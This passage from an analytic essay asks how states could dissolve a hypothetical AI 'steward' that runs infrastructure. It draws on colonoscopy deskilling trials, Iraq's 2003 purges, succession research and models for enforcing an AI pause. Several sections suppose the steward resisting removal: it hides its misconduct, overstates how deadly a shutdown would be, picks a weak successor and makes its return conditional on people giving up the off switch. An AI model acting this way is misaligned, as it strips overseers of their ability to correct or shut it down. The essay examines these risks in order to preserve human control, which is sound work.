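A Norwegian trial from June 2026 is closer to a dissolution because it removed the AI altogether. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The outcome measure was the number of examinations that found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. Such polyps are easier to record than adenomas, but counting them is a less well-tested measure of quality.

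| Doctors | Unaided, before AI | With AI | Unaided, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group was significantly better or worse after losing the AI than before getting it. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain almost vanishes after adjustment for differences between patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. Their trial can't show whether this is right, because its margin of error for the experienced doctors allows a fall from 28 percent to about 23, nearly as large as the Polish one.

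The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a three-year study of 53 doctors in which the better ones kept improving at unaided examinations after AI arrived, while the weaker ones showed no significant change. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

So experienced people may well keep most of their skill through a short stewardship. But these doctors had all learned to do colonoscopies before the trials began. Nobody has studied a profession in which the newest members have never worked without AI, and a steward that served for decades would leave many such professions.

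### Iraq in 2003

In Iraq the skills still existed, but the occupiers dismissed many of the people who had them. American forces took Baghdad on 9 April 2003, and Paul Bremer arrived in May to run the occupation. His Order 1, of 16 May, removed everyone in the top four ranks of Saddam Hussein's Ba'ath Party from public jobs. According to the Middle East Institute, it also removed full party members of any rank from the top three levels of management in government institutions.

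Bremer expected this to affect about 20,000 people. Pfiffner (2010), in *US Blunders in Iraq*, puts the total at 85,000 to 100,000, including 40,000 schoolteachers who had joined the party to keep their jobs. The health ministry lost a third of its staff and eight of its top twelve officials. RAND, cited by Britain's Iraq Inquiry, gives a much lower count of 10,000 people leaving office in the first three months, fewer than the number of senior jobs that normally change hands with a new American administration.

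A week later, Order 2 dissolved the armed forces, which had 385,000 members. Before the invasion, American planes had dropped leaflets promising Iraqi soldiers a place in the new army if they didn't fight. Many went home and waited. By mid-May, 137,000 people had registered to return, but Bremer told American officers to stop negotiating with them.

Armed resistance grew quickly. *An Autopsy of the Iraq Debacle* (Byman, 2008) reports several hundred attacks on coalition forces in June and about a thousand in November, while American deaths in hostile incidents rose from 15 a month to 58. Public services suffered too. *Lessons of De-Baathification in Iraq* (International Center for Transitional Justice, 2013) attributes the collapse of many state functions to the purge.

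Researchers disagree about how much of the violence to blame on the orders. Pfiffner blames them heavily, because they left hundreds of thousands of people, many of them armed and trained, without pay and removed the technicians who ran the electricity and water. Bremer replied that the army had already disbanded itself. RAND's *Occupying Iraq* agrees that the army had deserted en masse, along with much of the police, and the Iraq Inquiry's *Security Sector Reform* notes that former soldiers could still apply to join the new army. But Pfiffner cites intelligence estimates that most of the old army could have returned to work within two weeks.

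Byman thinks the orders made things much worse, but doubts that changing any single policy would have dramatically altered the early months. An analysis on the website HistoryCentral goes further and argues that most of the armed opposition came from the invasion itself and would probably have arisen anyway. The timing favours Byman, since looting began as soon as Baghdad fell and American soldiers killed 15 people in Fallujah on 28 April, before either order.

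Pfiffner quotes the sociologist Max Weber, who observed that a conqueror need only replace the top officials, because the rest of the bureaucracy will keep working. After a steward is dissolved, there may be no other officials to keep working. Iraq could at least take people back, and the American commander in Kirkuk exempted teachers and doctors from Order 1 on his own authority. Such exemptions would not help a country that had stopped training doctors 30 years earlier.

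In other ways, a steward's departure could be easier. Idle robots don't need an income and won't join an insurgency. The nearest equivalent to the Ba'athists would be the people who had worked with the steward, such as engineers who maintained its equipment. They would know the most about its systems, but if the public had come to hate the steward, a new government would want to fire them first. According to ICTJ, Iraq's main lesson for that government would be to judge people by what they did and not by their rank.

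### When switching off costs too much

Dependence also matters while the steward is still in office, because it affects whether anyone can credibly threaten to remove it. The argument that dependence cancels the right to dissolve a steward goes like this:

1. The right restrains a steward only if the steward expects people to use it in response to misconduct.
2. People will use it only if they think that keeping the steward would be worse than switching it off.
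3. The longer people rely on the steward, the more harm switching it off would do.
4. Eventually that harm would be greater than the harm from almost any misconduct.
5. From then on, the steward can do almost anything without fear of dissolution, and the right exists only on paper.

Suppose an abrupt shutdown would kill 2 percent of the population as power, water and medicine failed. A public that counted only deaths would tolerate any misconduct that killed fewer. If it thought there was only a 20 percent chance that the steward was at fault, the suspected misconduct would have to kill 10 percent before a shutdown seemed worthwhile. The right to shut the steward down would still deter anything worse. Dependence therefore weakens the right gradually, and eliminates its deterrent effect only when a shutdown would be about as bad as the worst thing a steward could do.

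The weakest premise is that people will weigh the likely losses before they act. People have often revolted despite terrible losses and poor odds, and a steward could never be sure that they wouldn't do it again. But they would have to notice the misconduct first, and a steward that ran the hospitals and kept the public records could hide much of it. It could also exaggerate how many people a shutdown would kill.

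The harm from a shutdown also comes sooner than the benefit. If a steward wastes 1 percent of what people value every year, and shutting it down would destroy 40 percent of one year's total, the benefit would take 40 years to make up for the loss. Many of the people who went without services would die before then.

A good steward doesn't need to be afraid of anyone, but the right to dissolve a steward is insurance against a bad one. A bad steward could make itself harder to remove just by offering to do more and doing it well, which is also how a generous steward would behave.

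### Keeping people able to manage

Keeping humans in practice could stop the harm from a shutdown from growing, but regular practice may not be enough. After the AI arrived, the Polish doctors still did 47 percent of their examinations without it, yet their unaided detection rate fell. If the AI caused the decline, and if Pedersen and colleagues are right that the effect fades after the AI goes, then alternating days with and without AI may be a poor way to practise. Several months at a stretch without it might work better. That would be expensive, and some patients would get worse care so that their doctors could stay competent.

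Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, accepts that kind of waste to keep humans able to govern. He proposes protected budgets that only a supermajority could change, and a rule that humans must deliberate over the most important decisions, because people lose the ability to do so if they don't use it. In his simulation, weaker safeguards such as a right to contest AI decisions only delay the point of no return from 15–20 years to 25–35 years. These figures depend on numbers that Sahoo assumed, so they are not forecasts. But it is plausible that a right to contest decisions does little for people who no longer understand them.

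Engineers could keep simple controls, spare parts and printed instructions at every power station as manual backups. These would work only if the grid still resembled the one they were made for, so the steward would have to give up any improvement that humans couldn't operate. Everyone would pay more for electricity each year to prepare for a shutdown that might never come. After 20 years without one, a government short of money would be tempted to stop funding the backups.

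Rehearsals would show whether the training and the backups worked. In the invented case, the steward could stop running one state's grid for a week each month, so that each state had a turn every year. People would see for themselves what a shutdown disrupts, and operators would improve with each drill. If the steward kept giving reasons to postpone the drills, that would be a warning sign.

A drill is still much easier than a dissolution. A state in difficulty during a drill can borrow engineers and electricity from the other eleven, but after a full shutdown all twelve would need help at once. States also can't safely rehearse life without the ban on rival AI, because a week without monitoring gives somebody a week's head start on a forbidden project. Some people would probably die in the drills, so politicians would want to hold them in mild weather. Even so, rehearsals are the most valuable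 of these measures, because written plans, like those that large banks must keep for their own failure, can't show whether anyone is able to carry them out.

### A bad first month

Suppose the twelve states switch off their steward without any of this preparation. Engineers get the grids running on simpler software, but they have to cut the power in rotation. After a month, the two large states have electricity for 18 hours a day, while the ten small ones, which have fewer engineers, have it for six. Water pumps stop and vaccines spoil. The steward's weights are in a vault, and running them would probably bring the power back within a day.

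In *Affective Preconditions for AI Safety*, Kim (2026) uses "reactivation resistance" to mean people's ability to keep a system off when they are under pressure to restart it. He argues that regular use of AI makes people attached to it and less able to tolerate its absence. His evidence comes from studies of 301 American adults and 234 Singaporean students, but neither group had to live without electricity. In this hypothetical case, cold and hunger would probably be much stronger reasons to restart the steward than attachment.

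Kim's other example is a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026. Within nine days, the company refused a demand, the president imposed a ban and the military ordered a transition. By Kim's account, the system changed providers and kept operating. People who can't restart their steward might likewise turn to any other AI that could run a power grid, including a forbidden one.

Fear of a race would add to the pressure. If an intelligence explosion takes a large state about 34 days, one that began on the first day would be nearly finished by the end of the month, and with the monitoring network down, the state's neighbours might not know about it. They would want the steward back for protection as well as for power.

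If any seven of the twelve states can unlock the weights, seven small ones could vote to restart the steward over the objections of both large ones. A large state close to having its own superintelligence would then have a strong reason to stop them by force. If all twelve must agree, that state could block the restart by refusing its consent.

Whether to restart the steward depends partly on whether the worst is over. If deaths halve each month as engineers gain experience, the first month accounts for half of all the deaths the shutdown will cause, and a restart would undo the shutdown after those deaths had already happened. If medicine and spare parts are running out, the second month could be worse than the first. After 30 days, nobody would know which was true. A limited AI that could only balance the grids would be much safer than restarting the steward, but it would have to have been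 built and tested before the shutdown.

A restarted steward would be in a stronger position than before, because everyone would know that they had lasted only a month without it. It might offer to return on condition that they gave up the switch, and a government with people dying in its hospitals might agree. Even if it set no conditions, persuading people to dissolve it again would be harder because they would remember what happened the first time.

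## Settled succession and the record of rulers and organisations that ended

The twelve states in that bad first month had switched off their steward without agreeing on what would replace it. Human rulers often die or lose power, some with a known heir and some without, so political scientists have been able to measure how often the whole system of government falls with them and whether an heir helps. The results are more reassuring than the history of palace murders might suggest. But a new king has roughly the same powers as the old one, and no human could do the job of a superintelligence.

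### What makes a power vacuum

Scholars of international relations use "power vacuum" in at least two ways. Kassab, in *Power Vacuums and Global Politics*, means a territory without any legitimate state authority, which other states, criminal gangs or terrorist networks may try to control. Graefrath (2023), in *Power Vacuums in Great Power Politics*, means the collapse of international authority, as when an empire falls or a great power leaves a region. By that definition, a country can be in a power vacuum and still have a working government. Graefrath argues that whether outside powers send troops or only give money and weapons to local allies depends partly on whether national authority has collapsed too.

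A steward that only policed borders and AI would leave a vacuum in Graefrath's sense. If it also ran courts and hospitals, it could leave one in Kassab's sense as well, which would be much worse.

Graefrath (2024) argues in *The false peril of great power retrenchment* that a great power can bring its soldiers home without opening a vacuum, though politicians often assume otherwise. Authority depends on both the capability to force people to obey and legitimacy, meaning that most people obey without being forced. Rivals get their chance when authority collapses, which can happen while the soldiers are still there and may not happen after they leave. The Soviet Union withdrew all its troops from Romania by the summer of 1958 but went on controlling the country through local leaders, which Graefrath calls "delegating". Britain's departure from India was closer to "abandoning", in which a great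 power gives up its economic and diplomatic influence along with its troops. Of the four kinds of withdrawal Graefrath describes, only abandoning almost always opens the way for rivals.

A steward can't delegate in this sense. Romania's leaders knew Soviet troops could come back, as Hungary had learned in 1956. But after a steward is dissolved, its deputies have only their own strength to rely on. They may inherit some of its legitimacy but almost none of its capability. Graefrath also thinks the reason delegation has seldom failed is that great powers try it only when they are nearly certain it will work. People who dissolve a steward in an emergency can't be so selective.

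### The successor's dilemma

Naming an heir is dangerous for a ruler for life, but so is not naming one, as Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) explain in *Delivering Stability*. Without an heir, the ruler's supporters can't count on anyone to reward their loyalty later. They expect and prepare for a struggle, and may be tempted to seize power before somebody else does. Naming an heir reassures them, but the heir then gains from the ruler's death and has time to collect allies. The political scientist John Herz called this second danger the "crown-prince problem" in 1952.

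The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1987 that letting the eldest son inherit, a rule known as primogeniture, largely solves both problems. Everyone knows who is next, and the heir is young enough to wait. Some simple arithmetic shows why age matters. Suppose that an heir expects to live R more years and the ruler w more. Waiting gives the heir R − w years on the throne. A coup today gives all R years if it succeeds, which it does with probability p, and nothing if it fails. The coup is therefore worth trying when

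p > 1 − w/R

If the king has ten years left to live, a son with 40 years left needs a better than 75 percent chance of success for a coup to be worth attempting, while a brother with 15 years left needs only 33 percent. A brother who expects to die before the king gains nothing by waiting.

Most autocrats avoid naming a successor, partly because the successor may turn on them and their supporters may reject the choice. In Kazakhstan, Nursultan Nazarbayev resigned as president in 2019 after 29 years and handed the job to a successor he had chosen, but he kept much of his power as chairman of the Security Council. During mass protests in January 2022, the successor forced him out of the council and arrested some of his powerful allies (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022, *After Putin*). In Zimbabwe, the army removed Robert Mugabe after 37 years in power, when he seemed to be preparing his wife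 to succeed him.

### Eight centuries of European monarchs

Kokkonen and Sundell tested Tullock's argument on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic enemies murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war. Some states practised primogeniture. In others the elite elected the king, usually from a royal family, or the throne passed to the king's eldest brother. The last column of the table gives a rough yearly risk of being deposed, which is the share deposed divided by the average reign.

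| Rule of succession | Monarchs | Deposed | Average reign | Rough risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldest son | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 0.7% |
| Election | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 4.0% |
| Eldest brother | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 6.3% |

These differences could have other causes, since kings grew safer over the centuries for many reasons. After allowing for the date, the presence of a parliament, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state, Kokkonen and Sundell still found that the risk of deposition was 63 percent lower under primogeniture than under election. A king who was already secure might also have found it easier to impose primogeniture. To check this, they compared monarchs of the same state under different rules, and the risk was still 66 percent lower under primogeniture. This is good evidence for Tullock's argument, though only 12 states changed their rules.

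Monarchs whose brothers succeeded them were about four times as likely to lose the throne as those whose sons did. This result is less convincing because a rebel who overthrows a king will probably not crown the king's son, so a successful coup can be the reason no son inherited.

Kokkonen and Sundell conclude that having no clear heir is safer for a ruler than having one of about the same age. Within the same state, rulers faced about 2.6 times as much risk under inheritance by brothers as under election. When they compared different states using the same controls, the gap was too small to rule out chance.

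These results concern the ruler's safety, but the people who dissolve a steward care more about what happens afterwards. Medieval and early modern successions were often violent. OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) says that a monarch's death began a period of insecurity that ended only when a new monarch was established on the throne. A known heir seems to have reduced this danger too. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* summarises a later study of 27 monarchies, in which primogeniture was associated with fewer coups and with fewer civil wars at succession.

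Primogeniture could put a child or a fool on the throne. In the eleventh and twelfth centuries, states that practised it lost more monarchs to foreign enemies than other states did. Kokkonen and Sundell estimate that it took 200 to 300 years for the benefits of internal peace to outweigh this weakness. Of the 19 states that always practised primogeniture, 10 survived to the end of the period, while none of the 11 that never adopted it did. States that have just lost their steward can't wait two centuries for the benefits of a succession rule to outweigh the risk of an incompetent successor, because a large rival might need only weeks to build a dangerous AI.

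### When dictators die in office

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016) found in *When Dictators Die* that a dictator's death in office is usually not especially destabilising, even though modern dictatorships seldom have a formal line of succession. They studied all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. According to their Good Authority article, *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, the same regime was still in power a year later in 87 percent of cases and five years later in 76 percent. When autocrats left in other ways, such as coups, revolts and term limits, the figures were 43 and 32 percent. A coup took place in the same year as 6 percent of the deaths and 32 percent of the other exits.

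Chaos does not always follow when a supreme authority disappears. The dictators who died in office had ruled for 16 years on average, long enough to present themselves as indispensable, but most of them were not. Uzbekistan's Islam Karimov ruled for a quarter of a century, and when he died in 2016, the prime minister took over smoothly, although the constitution named someone else.

The people around a dying dictator have chosen to support him rather than overthrow him. They have good jobs and a lot to lose from a fight, so they quickly agree on a replacement. By contrast, a coup or a revolt happens because powerful people or crowds already want change. Much of the gap between 87 and 43 percent therefore reflects the state of the regime beforehand, rather than how much gentler a natural death is.

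The 87 percent figure is hard to apply to a steward because humans have to decide to dissolve one, whereas nobody decides when a dictator dies of natural causes. If everyone agrees to the dissolution and knows the date, it may be about as calm as a natural death. A disputed dissolution is more like a revolt, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to it.

The result also depends on who is left to govern. When the ruler died, 6 percent of dictatorships with a strong party or similar institution collapsed, compared with 22 percent of those built around one person. Even 22 percent is fairly low, but the most personal dictator still needs ministers, police chiefs and tax collectors, who meet when he dies and choose a successor. A steward could do all of their jobs itself. After a generation of this, there might be no such group, or only one that had never governed.

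Long-serving dictators show a milder version of this. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz consider autocrats since the Cold War who had ruled for at least 20 years. A year after they left, by whatever route, the old regime survived in 45 percent of cases, a new dictatorship had replaced it in 31 percent, and a democracy had in 24 percent. Democracy followed in 48 percent of cases when the ruler had served less than 20 years. Democracy is probably less likely after long rule because rulers who last that long have weakened institutions, pushed aside competent officials and undermined civil society. A steward could do similar damage unintentionally, by being better at the work than everyone else.

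### When somebody removes the ruler

Assassinations usually come without warning, unlike natural deaths, so they are a closer match for an emergency dissolution. Their effects are hard to isolate, though, because people try to kill leaders in countries that are already in trouble. In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken got around this by comparing successful and failed attempts on national leaders from 1875 to 2004. Once someone has fired the gun or set off the bomb, luck largely decides whether the leader dies, so the two groups of countries should otherwise be similar. Of about 250 such attempts, 59 killed their target.

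A country was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after the killing of an autocrat than after a failed attempt on one. A leader's death tended to make small conflicts worse, though there was some evidence that it shortened wars that were already intense. The effect on small conflicts is more worrying in the case of a steward, because a steward that keeps the peace would leave few intense wars to shorten, but possibly many small disputes that it had suppressed without settling.

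The United States and Israel went to war against Iran on 28 February 2026, and their first strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and several senior commanders. *Why Decapitation Doesn't Necessarily Defeat a Regime* (2026) points out that a new supreme leader emerged and that the country's political structure was still intact almost seven months later. In July, however, *Who is in charge of Iran?* (Goat, 2026) described various factions trying to exploit the new leader's enforced absence. A foreign attack gives a regime a reason to hold together, but a worldwide steward would leave no outside enemy to unite against.

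The essay on Iran draws on the political scientist Robert Pape to explain why killing leaders so often achieves less than the attackers hoped. Modern war is too complicated for anyone to direct in detail from the top, so even very centralised governments have to let people in the field make decisions, and those people carry on when the leader dies. Stalin's supreme command, for example, sent representatives to the front with authority to take charge on the spot.

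A superintelligence might not need deputies who can act alone, because it could plausibly direct every robot and power station itself, from moment to moment. If it did, a world under a steward would be far easier to paralyse than Iran was, and the regimes and movements that survived their leaders would be a poor guide to it. The steward's designers could avoid this by making it work through human officials or limited local AI systems, each with real authority over a region or a service. That would be slower and lead to more mistakes, but it would leave officials or systems in place that were used to making decisions.

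### When the organisation itself ends

In all of these cases except a few revolutions, the office outlived its holder. A steward's office ends with the steward, so the closest precedents are probably organisations that closed. In *Death of International Organizations* (2020), Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 had ceased to exist. Hardly any of these closures caused a war, but that is weak evidence about what would follow a steward's dissolution, because the member governments had kept their own armies and officials all along.

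The League of Nations came closest to having a general duty to keep the peace, and its dissolution was orderly. Governments set up its successor, the United Nations, before dissolving it. The UN Charter came into force in October 1945, and the League's Assembly voted to dissolve the League in April 1946. The UN received the League's buildings in Geneva, its library and its archives, while a small board stayed on until 1947 to settle the League's accounts. A new international court replaced the old one under a very similar statute.

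The League's duties did not all pass to the UN together. The UN was willing to continue most of the League's technical work, such as drug control and statistics, but wanted to consider political functions case by case. Most territories that League members had governed under its mandates passed into a new UN trusteeship system. South Africa refused to hand over South West Africa, now Namibia, and later argued that its obligations had lapsed when the League did. The dispute lasted until Namibia became independent in 1990.

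A state that had promised a steward not to train frontier AI could similarly argue that the promise ended with the steward. States could prevent this fairly easily by also making their promises to one another, and by naming the successor institution in the text while the steward still exists.

The League's handover is less encouraging about peacekeeping, because by 1946 the League had no peacekeeping left to hand over. It had failed to stop Japan in Manchuria or Italy in Ethiopia, and then a world war had broken out. The winners of that war designed the UN and supplied whatever force it had. The handover is therefore evidence that buildings, files and technical duties can pass smoothly to a successor that is already running, but not that control of the world's security can.

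### Choosing a steward's successor

Suppose the twelve states in the invented case want a joint council to run the monitoring network and enforce the ban on frontier AI after the steward is dissolved. They could choose the council early, choose it at the last minute, or let the steward choose it.

Choosing the council early gives it time to recruit inspectors and gives everyone else time to get used to it. Rival claimants also have less reason to prepare for a struggle. But council members then have a crown prince's motive to take power early. A member who is 12 years from retirement and has to wait ten years for the dissolution would, like a king's brother, have only two years in power. By the earlier formula, trying to bring the date forward is worthwhile if the chance of success is better than one in six. The member can't overthrow a superintelligence, but could succeed by convincing whoever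 holds the switch that the steward is faulty.

Unlike a prince, a council can outlive its members, so the states could found it early and bar anyone who sits on it before the dissolution from sitting on it for the first five years afterwards. Its members would then gain little from an early end. The bar should cover only the top seats, since the inspectors and engineers need to stay, and an organisation made up entirely of beginners would be a disaster in the first month. Just as an heir should not be the king's doctor, council members should not control the switch that dissolves the steward, because they might still gain from using it early.

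Their governments are harder to deal with, because a large state that expects to dominate the council has a motive to hasten the steward's dissolution no matter who the chair is. Rotating the chair, or choosing one by lot after the shutdown, would weaken that motive but not remove it.

Kokkonen and Sundell found that having no clear heir is safer than having a rival of similar age, but waiting until the end to choose a successor mainly protects the ruler. If the goal is peace after the steward has gone, the coordination problem is the bigger danger, because all twelve states would spend the last years preparing for a contest. And if an emergency ended the steward early, there would be no chosen successor.

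The steward would know the candidates better than any voter could, and two hostile states might both accept its judgment when neither would accept the other's. But there are several reasons not to let it choose its successor. If people dissolve the steward because of a fault, that fault may also have led it to choose badly. A steward that would prefer to stay in office has a reason to pick a hopeless successor, so that nobody dares to switch it off. It might also change its mind. Kokkonen and Sundell note that monarchs who could appoint an heir often delayed or switched candidates, and they trace the Norman invasion of England in 1066 to that kind of confusion. Even a good choice could fail if an angry public rejected anyone the steward had recommended.

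It would be better for the steward to publish its opinion of the candidates and for humans to choose among them, under a rule they had fixed years before. The rule should include an automatic order of succession for each function, so that if the steward goes down overnight, everyone knows which body runs the monitoring network the next morning and which one takes over if the first can't act. This order is easy to write down, but it is harder to get others to obey the successor, because the council would inherit a title and whatever compute and inspectors the twelve states had agreed to give it, whereas an heir to a medieval throne inherited the king's soldiers.

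## Replacing the steward's enforcement with an agreement among states

A council that takes over the ban on frontier AI has no superior power behind it, so its members have to enforce the ban on one another. To do that, they need to detect forbidden projects, have enough time to respond, and have a credible response, meaning one that the other states would carry out and that would leave the violator worse off. According to Gan, an American assessment of the START nuclear treaty similarly distinguished between collecting information, judging whether a violation mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time.

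Under a steward, everyone could count on the enforcer to act. Among states, any part of enforcement can fail while the others work. Even excellent inspectors achieve little if their governments won't act on what they find, and a government that is determined to act can't stop a project it learns about only after the project is finished.

### How long two rivals could keep a pause

*Agreements Have a Clock* models two countries that stop making their AI more capable but continue their safety research. The leader is six months ahead. At first, about 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader halts and the follower secretly carries on, the follower has less and less to copy, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six.

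Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating later has more of it. After one year of honest compliance, it would need 8.61 months to catch up, and after two years, 5.74 months. An inspector who compared the two countries' best models would see the same gap throughout.

Gan then asks whether the two would pay for enough monitoring. Each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that breaks out gets 3.2 if the other doesn't answer in time. A country that keeps waiting while its rival advances gets only 0.6, so once it discovers the cheating it does better to restart its own program, and the cheat's payoff falls to 1. If p is the chance that the other side finds out in time, cheating stops being attractive when

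1 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p) ≤ 2.5

which means that p must be at least 32 percent. In the model, p = 1 − e^(−mw), where w is the response window in months and m is the intensity of monitoring, measured as the average number of findings a month it would produce against a cheat. A shorter window needs more intense monitoring. Each country pays 27m for it, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 that it gains from a pause.

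| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Payoff from pausing, after paying for monitoring | Payoff from racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 | 1 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.49 | 1 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 | 1 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 | 1 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 | 1 |

The two payoffs are equal at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months. After that, the countries could still deter each other, but doing so would cost them more than the agreement is worth. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can be sustained until month 31.8. If it costs twice as much, the agreement never starts. If a government needs two months to restart its own program, the break-even date comes forward from month 18.9 to month 10.9, while a verified promise that both sides will do equal safety research moves it back to month 25.5.

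These dates are illustrative because Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost without any data on what governments want, and small changes to them affect the results a lot. The model is especially hard to use as a guide when Gan replaces the assumed risks with those of the underlying scenario, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. The leader would then rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout, so its threat to respond is not credible. After 6.1 months, safety research has reduced the risk enough to make the threat credible, but the agreement then lasts only until month 10.4. If a race carries a 28 percent risk of catastrophe, the threat is credible from the start, but avoiding the race is worth so little that the agreement fails almost immediately.

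Deterrence is also a lower standard than most people would want for superintelligence. At a 32 percent chance of timely detection, a country that cheats succeeds 68 percent of the time. By Gan's formula, cutting that success rate to 5 percent at the start of the pause would take nearly eight times as much monitoring, at over four times the price either country would accept. The calculation also leaves out mistakes, such as a government breaking out because it misjudged the odds.

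### Rivals who start level

After a dissolution, there may be no leader, since the two large states in the invented case start level. If merely passing the other side's best model were enough to win, a cheat would be ahead on its first day and no monitoring could deter it. Gan therefore asks how large a lead has to be before it is decisive, and measures it by the progress that an open, full-speed program would have made in its first Δ months. The response window is then

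w = (12 / ln 2) × ln(1 + (2^(Δ/12) − 1) / g)

where g is the number of times faster that research goes because compute has grown. By Gan's square-root rule, a hundredfold increase in compute gives g = 10. The next-to-last column of the table applies the formula to that increase.

| Lead that is decisive (Δ) | Window at the start of a pause | After two years | After compute has grown a hundredfold | Gan's last workable date |
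|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 1.7 months | 0.7 months | never |
| 9 months | 9 months | 2.7 months | 1.1 months | month 5.7 |
| 12 months | 12 months | 3.9 months | 1.7 months | month 12.4 |
| 18 months (the whole climb) | 18 months | 6.5 months | 2.9 months | month 22.8 |

If the steward banned software but let compute grow, an agreement between the two large states would begin with a window of three months at most, well below the 6.89 months that Gan's countries need. The agreement could work only if monitoring cost much less than Gan assumes: less than a quarter of Gan's figure for a decisive lead of 12 months, and less than about two-fifths for 18 months. That may be possible, because the steward's monitoring network would already exist and its records would show where the chips are. But Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the risk that inspectors who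 can see every training run will also see military secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this risk is a large part of why arms control is rare.

How long cheating takes also depends on how advanced AI was when development stopped. In Gan's scenario, countries pause just as AI becomes able to automate machine-learning engineering. If the steward's ban came earlier than that and nobody has a saved model, a cheater would need extra time to reach that level.

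With more than two states, the response can be stronger. Suppose one large state breaks out and the other eleven pool their compute, which gives them 70 percent of the world's total against its 30. By the formula, a 12-month lead would take the cheat about 50 days and the coalition about 33. The coalition could start up to 17 days late and still finish first, whereas the other large state, acting alone, would lose if it started even a day late. This assumes that eleven governments could merge their projects overnight, and they surely couldn't without practice. Responding this way also means answering one reckless race with another, and Gan finds that a mutual race remains a possible outcome even when an agreement could work.

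### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for such an agreement is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan calls for a deal among all the major powers, centred on a verified slowdown by the United States and China. In the mid-2030s, the two countries would pause AI development at roughly the level of the best human experts. They would build superintelligence in about 2040, or later if they still didn't know how to make it safe.

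Detecting a secret AI project depends on knowing where the chips are. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*, published on Astral Codex Ten, describes a plan in which the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace about 98.5 percent of existing ones, and move them into data centres that the other side can audit. According to the plan's calculations, a secret project using the untraced 1.5 percent would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Companies would also publish the activity of their research data centres in real time, so that competitors and foreign governments could raise the alarm.

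That 1.5 percent would be much less comfortable after a long stewardship. In the invented case, 1.5 percent of the world's compute is one and a half times all the compute that existed when the ban began. The states would need to account for nearly all their chips, and they would probably want to finish counting before the steward left.

Plan A aims to have the compute built up under the deal destroyed if the deal collapses. It calls this threat "mutually assured compute destruction". Each side has codes that can shut down the other's chips, and the plan also puts new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada. Co-author Daniel Kokotajlo explained the placement in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Troops could seize a rival's nearby data centres instead of having to fire missiles at a site outside Washington,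 and the staff would probably wreck their own chips first to keep them out of enemy hands.

Each country would also keep some compute in "cold storage", which its rival does not threaten. These reserves are smaller than the active stocks and are divided according to each country's share of compute before the deal, so that the old balance roughly returns if the deal collapses. In the scenario, the United States holds 35 percent of active compute in 2040, China 20 percent and everyone else 45 percent. Their shares of cold storage are 80, 8 and 12 percent.

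The states in the invented case could not simply copy this. Their data centres are already in their own territory, because the steward made it safe to build them there. A reserve that restores an earlier balance also requires every state to accept that balance, and the last one before the steward would be ten years out of date. A small state that had grown quickly under the steward's protection would be unlikely to agree to return to it.

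Plan A estimates about a 50 percent chance that the international slowdown it proposes would break down or seriously degrade within its first ten years. At a constant yearly rate, that is nearly 7 percent a year, and only a quarter of such deals would last 20 years. One author puts the chance that a secret project overtakes the deal, or is about to, at around 20 percent. The 50 and 20 percent estimates are personal judgments. Alexander gives this fragility as the main reason not to go too slowly, since a pause that outlasts its political support ends in the race it was supposed to prevent.

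### Whether anyone would destroy the compute

In a Forethought post, Tom Davidson doubts that the threat would work. Detection might take several days, and after years of growth in compute, an intelligence explosion could be over by then. A cheat might also have millions of expert-level AIs searching for weaknesses in the monitoring equipment. Destruction could also be slow, because the cheat could secretly disable the shutdown codes and fly in troops to defend its data centres. Davidson suggests keeping a country's forces far from its own data centres, and building guardrails into AIs everywhere so that they refuse to help anyone defeat the monitoring.

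A third power would make enforcement harder still, and twelve states would make it far harder. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would presumably be within reach of the United States and the rest within reach of China. The United States could then no longer destroy all of Europe's compute by itself, and would have to trust China to destroy the rest. China and Europe could even race together.

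Davidson worries most that a government able to destroy the cheat's compute would choose not to. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks would here protect the cheat. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed American data centres, the United States would destroy China's in return. The attacks would have to destroy factories and robots too, so both sides could lose most of their economies. China could avoid these losses by racing instead of attacking.

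Destruction might not help China win, since the United States could already have moved its model weights to safety. In 2040, it would also reduce China from more than half as much compute as the United States to a tenth as much, because only the cold storage would be left. A reserve that restores the old balance appeals to the side that was ahead, but it gives the other side a reason not to carry out the threat.

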